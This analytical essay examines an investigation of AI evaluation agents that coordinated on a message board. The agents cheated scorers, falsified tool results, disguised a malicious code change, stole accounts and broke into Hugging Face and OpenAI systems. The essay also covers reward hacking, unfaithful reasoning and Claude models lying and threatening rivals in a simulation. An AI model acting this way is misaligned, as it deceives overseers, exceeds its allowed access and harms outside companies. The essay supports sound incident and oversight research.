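Hundreds of agents wrongly treated the check as real, and only the evaluation's configuration revealed the mistake. More transcripts would not have helped, because the agents' reasoning would have looked the same whether or not the check existed (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Their agreement added little evidence, since they had read the same paper and the same board. Their own experiments did not settle the question either. One of the most successful revealed only the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

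The configuration shows that the scorer was lax, which the agents did not know. Someone with only the transcripts might conclude instead that a strict scorer had blocked the easy cheat and driven the agents to more extreme measures. Making the scorer less strict would have changed nothing unless someone had also told the agents. The configuration also shows that OpenAI's scores for this evaluation could not distinguish an agent that had used the specified flaw from one that had calculated its flag.

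#### Deceiving a scorer or deceiving people

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts they studied were clearly interested in altering those transcripts, and around half were by looser criteria. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the agent had falsified tool results. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. A falsified transcript can mislead a person as easily as a program, so the falsification does not show whom the agents wanted to deceive.

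Telling these explanations apart therefore requires the chain of thought. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agent's written reasoning about altering its transcript was about the scorer. Searches for plans to deceive humans turned up only rare, weak examples.

The absence of plans to deceive humans in the agents' reasoning is stronger evidence if the agents thought nobody would read that reasoning, because they would then have had little reason to leave such plans out. The evidence suggests that they weren't guarding what they wrote. One agent wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?", and a search for agents disguising their reasoning to fool the scorer found none.

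The clearest exceptions involved the targets of the attack. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it as routine diagnostics. Another had several stolen accounts and requested access to a dataset from one that looked well established, because that request was more likely to succeed. Agents also reasoned very often about getting past automated security checks at both companies. So their deception extended beyond the scorer, even if they rarely planned to mislead their overseers at OpenAI.

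The searches may have missed cases. GPT-5.6 Sol carried them out, and Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When it summarised the disguised code change, it did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified tool results. A classifier this lenient could easily find almost nothing even if some serious cases existed. The result is therefore good evidence that plans to deceive humans were uncommon, but weak evidence that there were no serious ones. Investigators could measure how often the classifier misses cases by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many it catches.

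#### Peer influence or self-selection

Several findings suggest that peers drew agents into the attack. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that a Hugging Face server would release private data. Later arrivals to the board joined the attack very quickly. Some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, and the classifier tagged 25 of the 100 agents that joined as following an assignment or a division of labour.

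The findings could also be explained by the agents on the board already being determined to cheat. Such agents would also switch to a promising method as soon as they heard of one. Participation may have risen sharply only because the board spread useful news, and an agent already set on cheating might mention its peers as an excuse. Anderson argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, and that this may have made them more receptive to one another. If so, both explanations are partly true, and we still don't know how much the board added.

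To find out, investigators would need to know what similar agents did without the board. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of agents on the board tried to break into an outside company. If 85% of comparable agents that never found the board also tried, peers made little difference, but if only 5% did, peers made a large difference. The transcripts from the board would look the same in both cases.

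Wijk and colleagues did not have this comparison. OpenAI compiled 1,196 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts by searching ExploitGym runs for the board's location in the package store, and most of the rest by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a sensible way to find the agents involved, and it captured nearly all of the board's activity, but it left out the tens of thousands of runs that never touched the board. Without those runs, Wijk and colleagues could not measure the board's influence, however well they read the transcripts.

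The package store provides limited evidence about how agents in general behaved. The part of the store that held the board contained about 18.8 million entries besides the messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate from a sample that over 90% of these related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Cheating was clearly widespread, but they do not report which agents created the entries. The entries could have come from thousands of agents that never saw the board or from the same 1,200 that used it.

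The investigators could run a partial test with the transcripts they had. Each includes what the agent did before it found the board, so they could compare its conduct before and after. Their report does not include this comparison, and the result would be ambiguous because agents may turn to riskier methods as their legitimate options run out, whether or not other agents are present.

A better comparison would use runs that never reached the board. Ezell and colleagues advise companies to store complete logs by default, which would preserve uneventful runs as well as harmful ones, at least for a time. Investigators could then match agents by model, task and budget, and by how far they had already searched the package store for a workaround. Without matching on that search, they would be comparing agents looking for a way to cheat with agents that were just doing their tasks.

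The timing of the incident provides one such group. The first agents in the investigators' set started at around 21:00 on 7 July, and OpenAI dates the first message after the rebuild to 16:01 the next day. Agents whose runs ended in those 19 hours had no board to find. They may still have been influenced by other agents, because the internal research model had trained while an earlier board was in use. But their transcripts would show how far they went when no other agent was there to encourage them.

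## How did the findings change as investigators received more logs?

Wijk and colleagues' set of transcripts from the message board grew from about 80 to about 1,300, but they never had transcripts of agents that stayed off the board. OpenAI provided the transcripts over three visits, and the investigators wrote up their findings after each one. The investigation is therefore a rough natural experiment, because circumstances changed the amount of data while the incident and the investigators stayed the same.

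By the third visit, the investigators also had better tools, more experience with the material and ten times as much capacity for AI analysis. Some of their later discoveries may therefore have had little to do with the extra transcripts. The comparison also relies on their own account of what they believed at each stage.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | Limit on AI analysis |
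|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | 40 million tokens a minute |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million tokens a minute |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million tokens a minute |

A token is a unit of text, roughly three-quarters of an English word. The 1.2 million entries contain about 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files. The entries far outnumber the messages because agents split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

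### The first two visits

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of board entries. The entries arrived late on the last day, which left little time for analysis.

The investigators could already establish some facts about individual agents, for example that the agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. But they did not know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts or how many it had left out. In their first draft, on 1 August, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

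On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen all the relevant activity. They also offered to continue without it, provided they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because it expected the full set to take substantial time to assemble.

During the second visit, the investigators reassembled many of the shared files, estimated when each action had happened and began to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They could now describe the main types of message and how conventions such as vetoes had developed. They remained very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was, because the board was full of assignments and plans but didn't show whether anyone had carried them out. To check, they needed the recipients' transcripts, and they had worked out that most of these were probably missing.

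### What the third set changed

On 12 August, nine days after the investigators' request, OpenAI told them it had collected a more complete set of transcripts. With these they could trace almost any message to its writer, and they learned that "PHASEONE" on the board was an agent's name, usually that of the coordinator PHASEONE[big]. They had previously thought it referred to a phase of a group project, which suggested that the group was following a plan with agreed stages, when much of the direction actually came from one agent.

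They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent. If several agents had shared a name, a "coordinator" might have been just a popular label. The new transcripts showed that each name usually referred to one agent, although agents sometimes confused one another.

Once they knew who had written what, the investigators could follow a project from one agent to the next. For example, agent 49903 proposed a series of experiments to observe the scorer, and several agents tried the idea on the morning of 9 July. Interest then faded until PHASEONE[big] read the early reports and assigned the work to two other agents, then later to a third. Many attempts failed on 10 July. Early on 11 July a volunteer, URI23816B, obtained the beginning of the scorer's command with technical help from about half a dozen agents.

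That was a small result for two days' work, but it answered part of the question that remained after the second visit. The agents had passed on results, divided up the work and acted on one another's requests. No single transcript covers the whole project, and its messages on the board are scattered among tens of thousands of others.

Tracing also helped distinguish copying from independent invention. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox (a folder where others could leave it messages) and announced it on the board. Another agent created one about five hours later, and the practice eventually spread. In its reasoning, the second agent described the mailbox as a new convention, which it was considering because the main list had become too crowded, so Wijk and colleagues think it had the idea independently. Someone who saw only the board would probably conclude that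 it had copied the first agent. The earliest clear case of copying they found came about eight hours after the second mailbox, when an agent inspected someone else's mailbox and decided to make its own.

The investigators also discovered the falsified tool results on the third visit, but they probably did not need the new transcripts to do so. At the rate they eventually found, about 7%, the earlier set of 285 transcripts would have contained about 20 affected ones. They noticed the problem only when they followed up their earlier search for deception with a new search for tampering, and more transcripts would not have helped if they had just repeated the earlier search.

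Other findings hardly changed. The investigators searched a small sample, then all 285 transcripts, then the full set for agents trying to deceive humans, and got much the same result each time. A few dozen transcripts were enough to learn what agents commonly wrote in their own reasoning, but the investigators needed nearly all of them to learn who had organised whom.

By the end, the investigators were short of time more than data. For example, in the set of 285, they had not found the agent that first set up cryptographic signatures, and they did not have time to look for it in the larger set.

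### How complete were the transcripts?

The investigators could estimate how much was missing because the board stored every message, whether or not OpenAI had handed over the writer's transcript. Their test had four steps:

1. Draw 100 messages at random from the board, excluding pieces of files.
2. Search the transcripts for the agents that wrote and read each message.
3. Use that context to pick out the messages about the attack on Hugging Face.
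4. Calculate the share of those messages whose writer is in the set.

During the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack, and the search found the writers of three (20%). A sample of 15 leaves a lot of room for chance. Suppose the set contained the writers of a share *p* of all attack-related messages. The probability of tracing exactly *k* of the 15 would be:

P(*k*) = C(15, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(15 − *k*)

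Here C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* messages from 15. A 95% interval excludes values of *p* that would make the actual result very surprising. The lower end is about 4%, the value of *p* that gives a 2.5% chance of tracing three or more messages. The upper end is about 48%, the value that gives a 2.5% chance of tracing three or fewer.

The interval of 4% to 48% narrowly supports the investigators' warning that they had only a minority of the activity. They could have been missing anywhere from about half of the attack to nearly all of it.

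The calculation also assumes that the search found every writer in the set, but the first search missed some. When OpenAI searched more closely for the writers of the same 15 messages, it found six. The interval for six of 15 is about 16% to 68%, so this sample alone was no longer enough to show that most of the activity was missing.

OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 messages at random, kept the roughly 300 that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of those to a transcript in the set (95% interval about 20% to 30%). Because this search had also missed some writers, OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30%. The investigators had been right that their set was missing most of the attack, even though OpenAI had chosen its transcripts by searching for signs of the attack.

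On the third visit, the investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July. For 93 of them, an AI agent found the exact action that wrote the message. It attributed six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not identify the source of the last one. (The published breakdown of the six adds up to seven, probably because one message appears in two categories.) This sample covered messages on every subject, so its 93% is not directly comparable with the earlier 20%, but the improvement is too large to be explained by the difference in subjects.

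Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The result of 99 out of 100 most likely means this, although its 95% interval extends down to about 94.6%. At that lower bound, agents outside the set would have written about 3,400 messages, nearly three times as many as the board received in its first three hours. The set could still be missing a small project, but not another group on the scale of the known one.

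The test cannot detect agents that read the board but never posted, or agents that communicated only elsewhere. It gives the most weight to agents that wrote the most, so it is better at showing that the main organisers are present than that every participant is.

### Gaps and alterations in the final data

An agent's transcript could be incomplete because its virtual computer sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of both the transcript and the agent's working memory. One agent sent two of the 100 sampled messages during a period that was later erased this way. In its later reasoning, the agent noticed messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

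Some transcripts also stopped too early. One sampled message appeared on the board 30 minutes after its writer's transcript ended, and another appeared two hours after. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They also estimate that 3–4% of the agents' activity after finding the board was lost to resets. Their initial calculation gave 7.5%, which they consider too high, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so outsiders cannot check the correction.

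The transcripts did not record the time of each action either. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them from their neighbours. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test favoured busy stretches with many known times, so errors are probably larger elsewhere.

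These errors hardly affect the order of the main events, which happened hours apart. They matter more for deciding which agent had an idea first. At least three agents appear to have falsified tool results shortly before the agent whose announcement made the practice popular. These agents may have discovered it independently, or the estimated times may be wrong. One case appears to predate the board, which the investigators consider an error.

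Agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through the package store during the period, and the investigators' more limited checks are consistent with this estimate. Agents exchanged files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets too, but AI scans of the transcripts suggest that these exchanges were a small minority of the relevant communication.

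OpenAI's report says that on 20 July its staff disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages, but the investigators' copy of the board came from only one section. The two accounts are compatible if most of the other sections held very little or came into use after 13 July. A list of the 311 sections with dates and message counts would show whether this is so.

The true share of transcripts with falsified tool results is probably somewhat higher than 7%, because the search missed at least one known case, in the transcript of the agent that started the board. A good enough falsification would also go undetected. The investigators doubt that any agent managed this, because they would expect to see intermediate attempts between the crude tests and a perfect forgery. The argument is reasonable, but weaker for attempts after 13 July, when the investigators' data ended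 and agents gained much more control over OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately see. But agents did alter results in the transcripts OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues, who guess that a scorer checking for cheating would have used transcripts like these. OpenAI may keep a separate log that the agents could not alter, or it may not have counted the small tests. It could resolve the discrepancy by identifying which log it meant and comparing that log with one of the altered transcripts. If the monitors read the altered version, an agent could mislead them about what it had done.

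### Why independent copies matter

The completeness test worked because different systems recorded the same events. The package store kept the messages, and the system running the agents kept the transcripts. When a reset erased an agent's record of sending a message, the message stayed on the board. If the investigators had reconstructed the board from the transcripts, every message would have had a known writer, and the set of transcripts would have looked complete no matter how many were missing.

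Two copies help only if the same fault or intruder cannot alter both. The board was vulnerable because agents gained administrator rights over the package store on 13 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators found that agents had tried to edit or delete messages, but found no attempt that succeeded. They had no transcripts from the agents that took over OpenAI's systems on 19 July, so they could not rule out later changes. Regular copies to a machine the agents could not reach would have shown whether messages had been changed.

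Hugging Face's records provided a check from outside OpenAI. On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package store and an account on an outside service that OpenAI had also just identified. Agents had broken into Hugging Face too, so they might have been able to alter its logs. But to hide the connection, they would have had to remove the same details from both companies' records.

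Outside copies also reduce the need to trust the company under investigation. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of redaction. Someone could check the transcripts against logs that OpenAI does not control for actions that reached Hugging Face, but there is no outside copy of the agents' reasoning.

### AI agents as investigators

The investigators got most of their evidence through AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered a small share of the attackers. These analysis agents searched the transcripts, often with the help of other agents, and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but an analysis agent had usually selected what they read. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

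The agents made serious mistakes. One left a lot of data out of an early draft of a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent asked to look for anything interesting made many claims that did not hold up. The classifier that sorted messages by project could not reliably distinguish tampering with transcripts from tampering with the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories.

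The agents were also too sympathetic to the attackers, as in the summary that played down the disguised code change. When the investigators asked another agent to review that case, it said the first account may have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. A second review by the same model is a poor safeguard against a bias that both agents share.

The investigators had reason to be wary of this model's reports. In June, METR (2026) had tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, it cheated more often than any publicly tested model before it and tried to cover its tracks. METR's estimates of how long a task it could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Cheating on its own tasks does not mean the model would misreport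 someone else's, but it makes that more of a concern.

Critics object that this method would fail in the most dangerous case. If models really were colluding against people, a model from the same family might protect the others, and its report would look like an honest one. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out lying by GPT-5.6 Sol, and that reading about agents helping one another might have encouraged it to collude. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that the researchers do not believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it depended so heavily on AI.

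They accepted the risk because people could not have done the work in the six days available on site. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take about 65 years of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

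This is a good reason to use AI, but it does not explain why Wijk and colleagues used only OpenAI's models. A model from another developer would be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's biases, and OpenAI could have run one with downloadable weights on its own computers, keeping the transcripts inside the company. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether they considered using another developer's model or whether OpenAI would have allowed it.

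Some findings depend more than others on the model's honesty. When an analysis agent reports that a particular agent wrote a particular message, a person can check the transcript. The timeline, the handovers between agents and the completeness test rest largely on such claims, though the investigators checked only some of them. A report that something is absent is much harder to check, because a person would have to repeat the whole search. A biased or dishonest analyst could therefore most easily distort the conclusions that agents rarely planned to deceive humans and that no agent tried to alert humans.

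Those are also the findings most worth checking with a second model. The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set, each for a defined behaviour. If OpenAI has kept the transcripts, an unrelated model could repeat the searches. People would then need to read only the passages where the two models disagreed, plus a random sample of those neither had flagged.

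## What do training records and reruns add to evaluation transcripts?

Even a flawless search of the July transcripts would not show whether the reasons the agents wrote down were the real causes of their actions, or why the model was inclined to act this way. Someone could test whether a written reason drove an agent's behaviour by running the agent again under changed conditions. They would have to look at the model's training to find out where the inclination came from.

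### Do agents write down their real reasons?

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

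In another experiment, a model was trained in six settings that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. So reward training can teach a model a habit that rarely shows up in its written reasoning.

A model's stated reasoning can mislead even when nobody has planted anything to make it do so. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B, and whether B is longer than A. Some models gave the same answer to both questions and argued plausibly for it each time. This happened at a rate of 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

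Written reasoning may be more informative on long tasks. METR repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, and the reasoning then almost always revealed the hint. Breaking into a company's servers also takes many steps that an agent can hardly plan without writing them down. The July transcripts are therefore probably a good guide to what the agents were trying to do at each step, but a weaker guide to their motives, because an agent can act on a motive without spelling it out.

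The July agents wrote openly about cheating, and Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that scorers ignore them. They may also have got this idea from the ExploitGym paper. A list of which training scorers could read the reasoning would help researchers decide between these explanations and judge how far to trust the reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that a model penalised heavily for writing about cheating kept cheating but learned to hide its intent.

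### How a rerun works

A rerun tests a possible cause by changing it. An investigator would go through these steps:

1. Choose a point shortly before the behaviour, for example just before the agent read a message about the attack.
2. Restore the same model version, the full prompt, and the files and tools as they were. Replace other companies' servers with imitations.
3. Run the agent from that point many times without changing anything, and count how often the behaviour recurs.
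4. Change one thing, such as removing the message or making the task solvable, and run the agent just as many times.
5. Compare the rates.

Models choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun that ends differently proves little. Investigators also need reruns with nothing changed, because they pick incidents that went badly. If the agent attacks in only 3% of these reruns, the original run was a rare outcome, and it would take a great many reruns to detect whether a change reduces attacks. The rerun's starting point also matters because once an agent has read a message, its notes and reasoning may repeat the content, so deleting the message would change little.

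In a hypothetical case, an agent fails to break into its assigned target. It then reads another agent's message about an outside company's poorly protected server and breaks into that server instead. Investigators restart the agent 100 times under each of four conditions and count the break-ins.

| | Message present | Message removed |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | 60 | 20 |
| Solvable task | 15 | 2 |

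With the impossible task, removing the message lowers the rate from 60% to 20%. The 95% interval for the difference is about 28 to 52 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the agent had written that it was continuing because its peers were, this drop would support its stated reason. A drop to only 58% would make that reason look more like an excuse.

The table also shows why investigators can't always divide responsibility between causes. Removing the message prevents 40 of the 60 break-ins, and making the task solvable prevents 45. The figures add up to more than 60 because many break-ins depended on both the message and the unsolvable task.

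All this would establish the effect of one message on one agent at one moment, but not what a group of agents would have done without the message. If ten agents had posted the same tip, removing one copy might change nothing, while removing all ten might prevent the attack.

Small effects can also build up in a group. Suppose each agent that breaks in recruits 1.2 others on average. The attack will tend to grow until no agents are left to recruit. If a change lowers that average to 0.8, the attack will tend to die out, and an attack that starts with one agent will involve an average of five in total (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). A change that looks modest in reruns of one agent could therefore determine whether the group mounts a large attack.

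To measure the message board's effect, investigators would have to rerun the whole group with and without it. The agents influence one another, so each group rerun counts as one observation, however many agents it includes. If the group attacked in 8 of 10 reruns with the board and 1 of 10 without it, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time. With 1,200 agents per group, those 20 reruns would require 24,000 individual agent runs. That is expensive, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July evaluations.

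### Could anyone rerun the July agents?

Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it ruled out the most direct test of why the agents attacked. OpenAI reports that it moved the affected versions to restricted storage, so it could still allow reruns later on isolated computers.

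GPT-5.6 Sol would be easier to test because the investigators already had access to it, and their set included 122 Sol transcripts that mentioned the board's location. They would still need a working copy of the package store, and the results might not apply to the internal research model.

When the agents' virtual computers were reset, the agents continued from an earlier point, so each reset was something like an accidental rerun. But it also erased the first attempt from the transcript, leaving little to compare with the second.

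After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises off-limits infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it replaced the short, generic prompts it gives research models with Codex's surrounding program and standing instructions, which encourage agents to stay within bounds.

This suggests that stronger instructions might have prevented much of the July activity, even though the agents already knew they were going beyond their task. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the program together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. The company also doesn't name the model it tested or say whether the test agents could reach a message board.

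### OpenAI's explanation from training

A rerun can show that a message or an impossible task made an attack more likely, but not why the model responded that way. In the invented case, 20% of runs without the message still ended in a break-in, and the reruns don't show where that tendency came from.

OpenAI reviewed reasoning, actions and outputs from past training and evaluation runs to look for the origin of the July behaviour. Its account includes four possible influences: reward hacking, persistence, training to work with other agents, and exposure to an earlier message board.

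#### Reward hacking

OpenAI found that the internal research model had earned reward for behaviour much like the attack. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original and copied it. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying computer and changed the time there.

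Cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the model, and unauthorised probing of infrastructure rose in at least one of them. Reward could have strengthened the behaviour, but the tasks may also have changed. If more of the later tasks were broken, more agents would have looked for workarounds even if the model's inclinations had stayed the same. A better test would give the same tasks to versions of the model saved at different points in training.

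Reward hacking also can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI notes that it occurs in every current frontier model, and most of those models have not attacked another company.

#### Persistence

OpenAI trained the internal research model to be highly persistent, and its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. OpenAI also reported that the 22% of tasks its models had never solved made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, which helps to show how much the impossible tasks mattered.

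Part of this effect may come from extra running time. An agent that solves its task can finish before it explores the package store, while an agent with an impossible task keeps going. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board if they had more room to reason. Reruns could separate the effect of time from the effect of an impossible task by keeping agents with solvable tasks running for just as long.

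Neither figure shows that training caused the persistence. The most useful record would show how training scored agents that stopped and reported a broken task. OpenAI admits that technical faults made some training tasks impossible to solve as intended. If stopping earned nothing and a workaround earned full reward, training would have taught agents to look for workarounds.

#### Training as subagents

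OpenAI trains its frontier models to divide work among a few subagents, which communicate through an official tool. It believes some models generalised from this to communicating through improvised channels. In rare cases during training, agents left notes in shared infrastructure, often as reminders to themselves. Other agents found the notes, concluded they were not alone and began to collaborate. In OpenAI's made-up example of this pattern, an agent offers the answer to one test question in a web address and asks for the answer to another.

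In the training run that OpenAI analysed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it. Agents might instead have learned to contact one another because it helped them earn reward on hard tasks, whether or not they had ever used the official tool. Anderson would find that more worrying than a side effect of subagent training.

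Training agents to communicate also differs from training them to obey. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks subagent training was an important reason agents deferred to one another. Reruns could test this by giving an agent the same assignment from an official coordinator in some runs and from a stranger on a message board in others. If the agent obeyed both equally often, it had not learned to tell authorised requests from unauthorised ones.

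Evidence from other companies would help too. According to Anderson, UK AISI found that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs. He thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but the company has not confirmed this. If Anthropic doesn't use such training, it can't be the only source of this behaviour.

#### Exposure to earlier message boards

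Willison notes that the internal research model could read earlier models' messages during training. Its agents may have learned the idea of a message board then, which would help explain why they had a new one within three days of the store's return.

Exposure can't explain how the practice began, though, because the agent that left the first note on 12 May had no known board to learn from. Judging by its reasoning, PHASEONE10841, which started the main July board, also seems to have discovered the idea on its own. It first tried to use folders in the store to cheat, and only hours later wrote, "Could communicate via cache names!" But an agent's reasoning may not show that it learned a habit in training, so the transcript can't rule out that the earlier board influenced it.

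#### Testing the four explanations

For each explanation, the table gives the training record that would help most and a stronger test that requires an experiment.

| Possible influence | Training record | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Rewards for cheating and for honest attempts at the same tasks, over time | Give saved versions of the model the same broken tasks |
| Persistence | Rewards for agents that stopped and reported a broken task | Train a version that earns reward for stopping |
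| Training as subagents | When each model first used the official tool, and when it first improvised a channel | Train versions with and without the tool |
| Earlier message boards | Runs that read a board, and their rewards compared with similar runs | Repeat the training without access to a board |

The records can rule out explanations. For example, if no training run in which the model read the board earned more reward than similar runs, it would be hard to argue that reward had taught the model to use one. But even if the records fit an explanation, something else could have caused the same pattern, which is why the experiments matter. They don't have to repeat all of training. OpenAI could start from a saved version of the model or use a smaller one, though a smaller model might not develop the same behaviour.

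Comparing models would take fewer resources. OpenAI's search for the board's location found 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale. If OpenAI launched equal numbers of agents on each model, the internal research model was about nine times as likely to reach the board, which would point to something in its training. If OpenAI launched nine times as many agents on the internal research model, there is almost no difference to explain. Knowing the number of runs for each model would settle this, provided the two had similar tasks and budgets.

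The 19 July intrusion into OpenAI's own systems involved another unreleased model. OpenAI describes it as a relative of its Astra model with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Agents running this model regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store. So this kind of behaviour did not require the internal research model's particular training, although the leftover keys and code made it easier.

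Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's explanation. Their agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI also redacted from their report some details of how it had trained and used the internal research model. For now, the explanation depends on OpenAI's reading of records that nobody outside the company has examined.

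### What happened when Anthropic removed the training

Anthropic went further with a different problem by changing a model's training and observing the result. The problem arose in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson quotes a description of Claude there as a model that "lies, forms illegal cartels, threatens rivals, and refuses to pay refunds".

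According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to training in business skills and training in resisting hostile agents. The second was a safety measure meant to stop other agents from exploiting Claude. Anthropic left both out when it trained Claude Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviours then disappeared.

Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, tested Opus 4.8 in May. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still formed price cartels, though less than earlier models did. The testers found no examples of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour they had seen in other recent Claude models. So the training that Anthropic removed may account for most of the lies and threats, but the cartels probably have at least one other cause.

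This is better evidence about causes than OpenAI's review, because Anthropic changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it. However, successive versions of Claude differ in other ways that might have contributed. Anthropic also removed both kinds of training together, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the business training, the training against hostile agents or the combination was responsible.

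Andon Labs found that the new model also performed much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models on Vending-Bench 2, where the goal is to make as much money as possible. It may have made less money because it stopped cheating. Or it may have lost some of the skill or drive to compete, and cheated less as a result. If so, the change might not reduce dishonesty in tasks unrelated to business.

Anthropic could separate these possibilities by training four copies from the same saved version: one with both kinds of training, one with neither, and one with each alone. If only the copies with business training lied and threatened rivals, that training would be the likely cause. OpenAI could use the same design for July, varying persistence training and subagent training, and count how often each copy contacts other agents without permission when given an impossible task.

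## How much can outsiders establish without a company's logs?

Only OpenAI can repeat its own model's training, but there is a serious argument that outsiders rarely need a developer's logs. Agents that cause harm have to act on a website, server or other system, and its owner has separate records. Agents also leave publicly visible messages and requests, and researchers can test explanations on agents they run themselves. The developer can't withhold this evidence or choose which parts of it to quote.

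The best support for the argument comes from September 2026, when researchers found thousands of messages that AI agents had left on a little-used German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used wikis in this way. Wijk and colleagues had spent six days inside OpenAI that summer working on a different incident. Neither their report nor OpenAI's explicitly mentioned the wiki, and outsiders can't request the logs of an incident they don't know about.

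### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face had the victim's records and strong reasons to study them, but it also used some of the attackers' logs to recover about 17,600 of their actions. According to the company's summary, which Schneier reproduces, staff retrieved these logs from the hijacked program on Modal while ending the intrusion. They matched the logs to commands, to answers submitted to the evaluation, and to Hugging Face's own records. The attackers had encrypted many of their instructions, and the company deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. Without the logs from Modal, Hugging Face would have seen only what reached its own servers.

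This work established the order of events and much of their extent. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach puts the first recovered command with full control of the outside program at 04:01 on 9 July, an hour and a half after the first recovered action. Most of the 17,600 actions failed (Fortune, 2026), so a list of only the successful ones would have made the attack look far more direct than it was.

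The timeline also showed that the recovered actions span four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems. According to the security news site breached.company, early coverage, including its own, had described a single agent working for about two days over a weekend. The figure of 17,600 is a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only part of the attackers' logs and had no second copy to show how much was missing.

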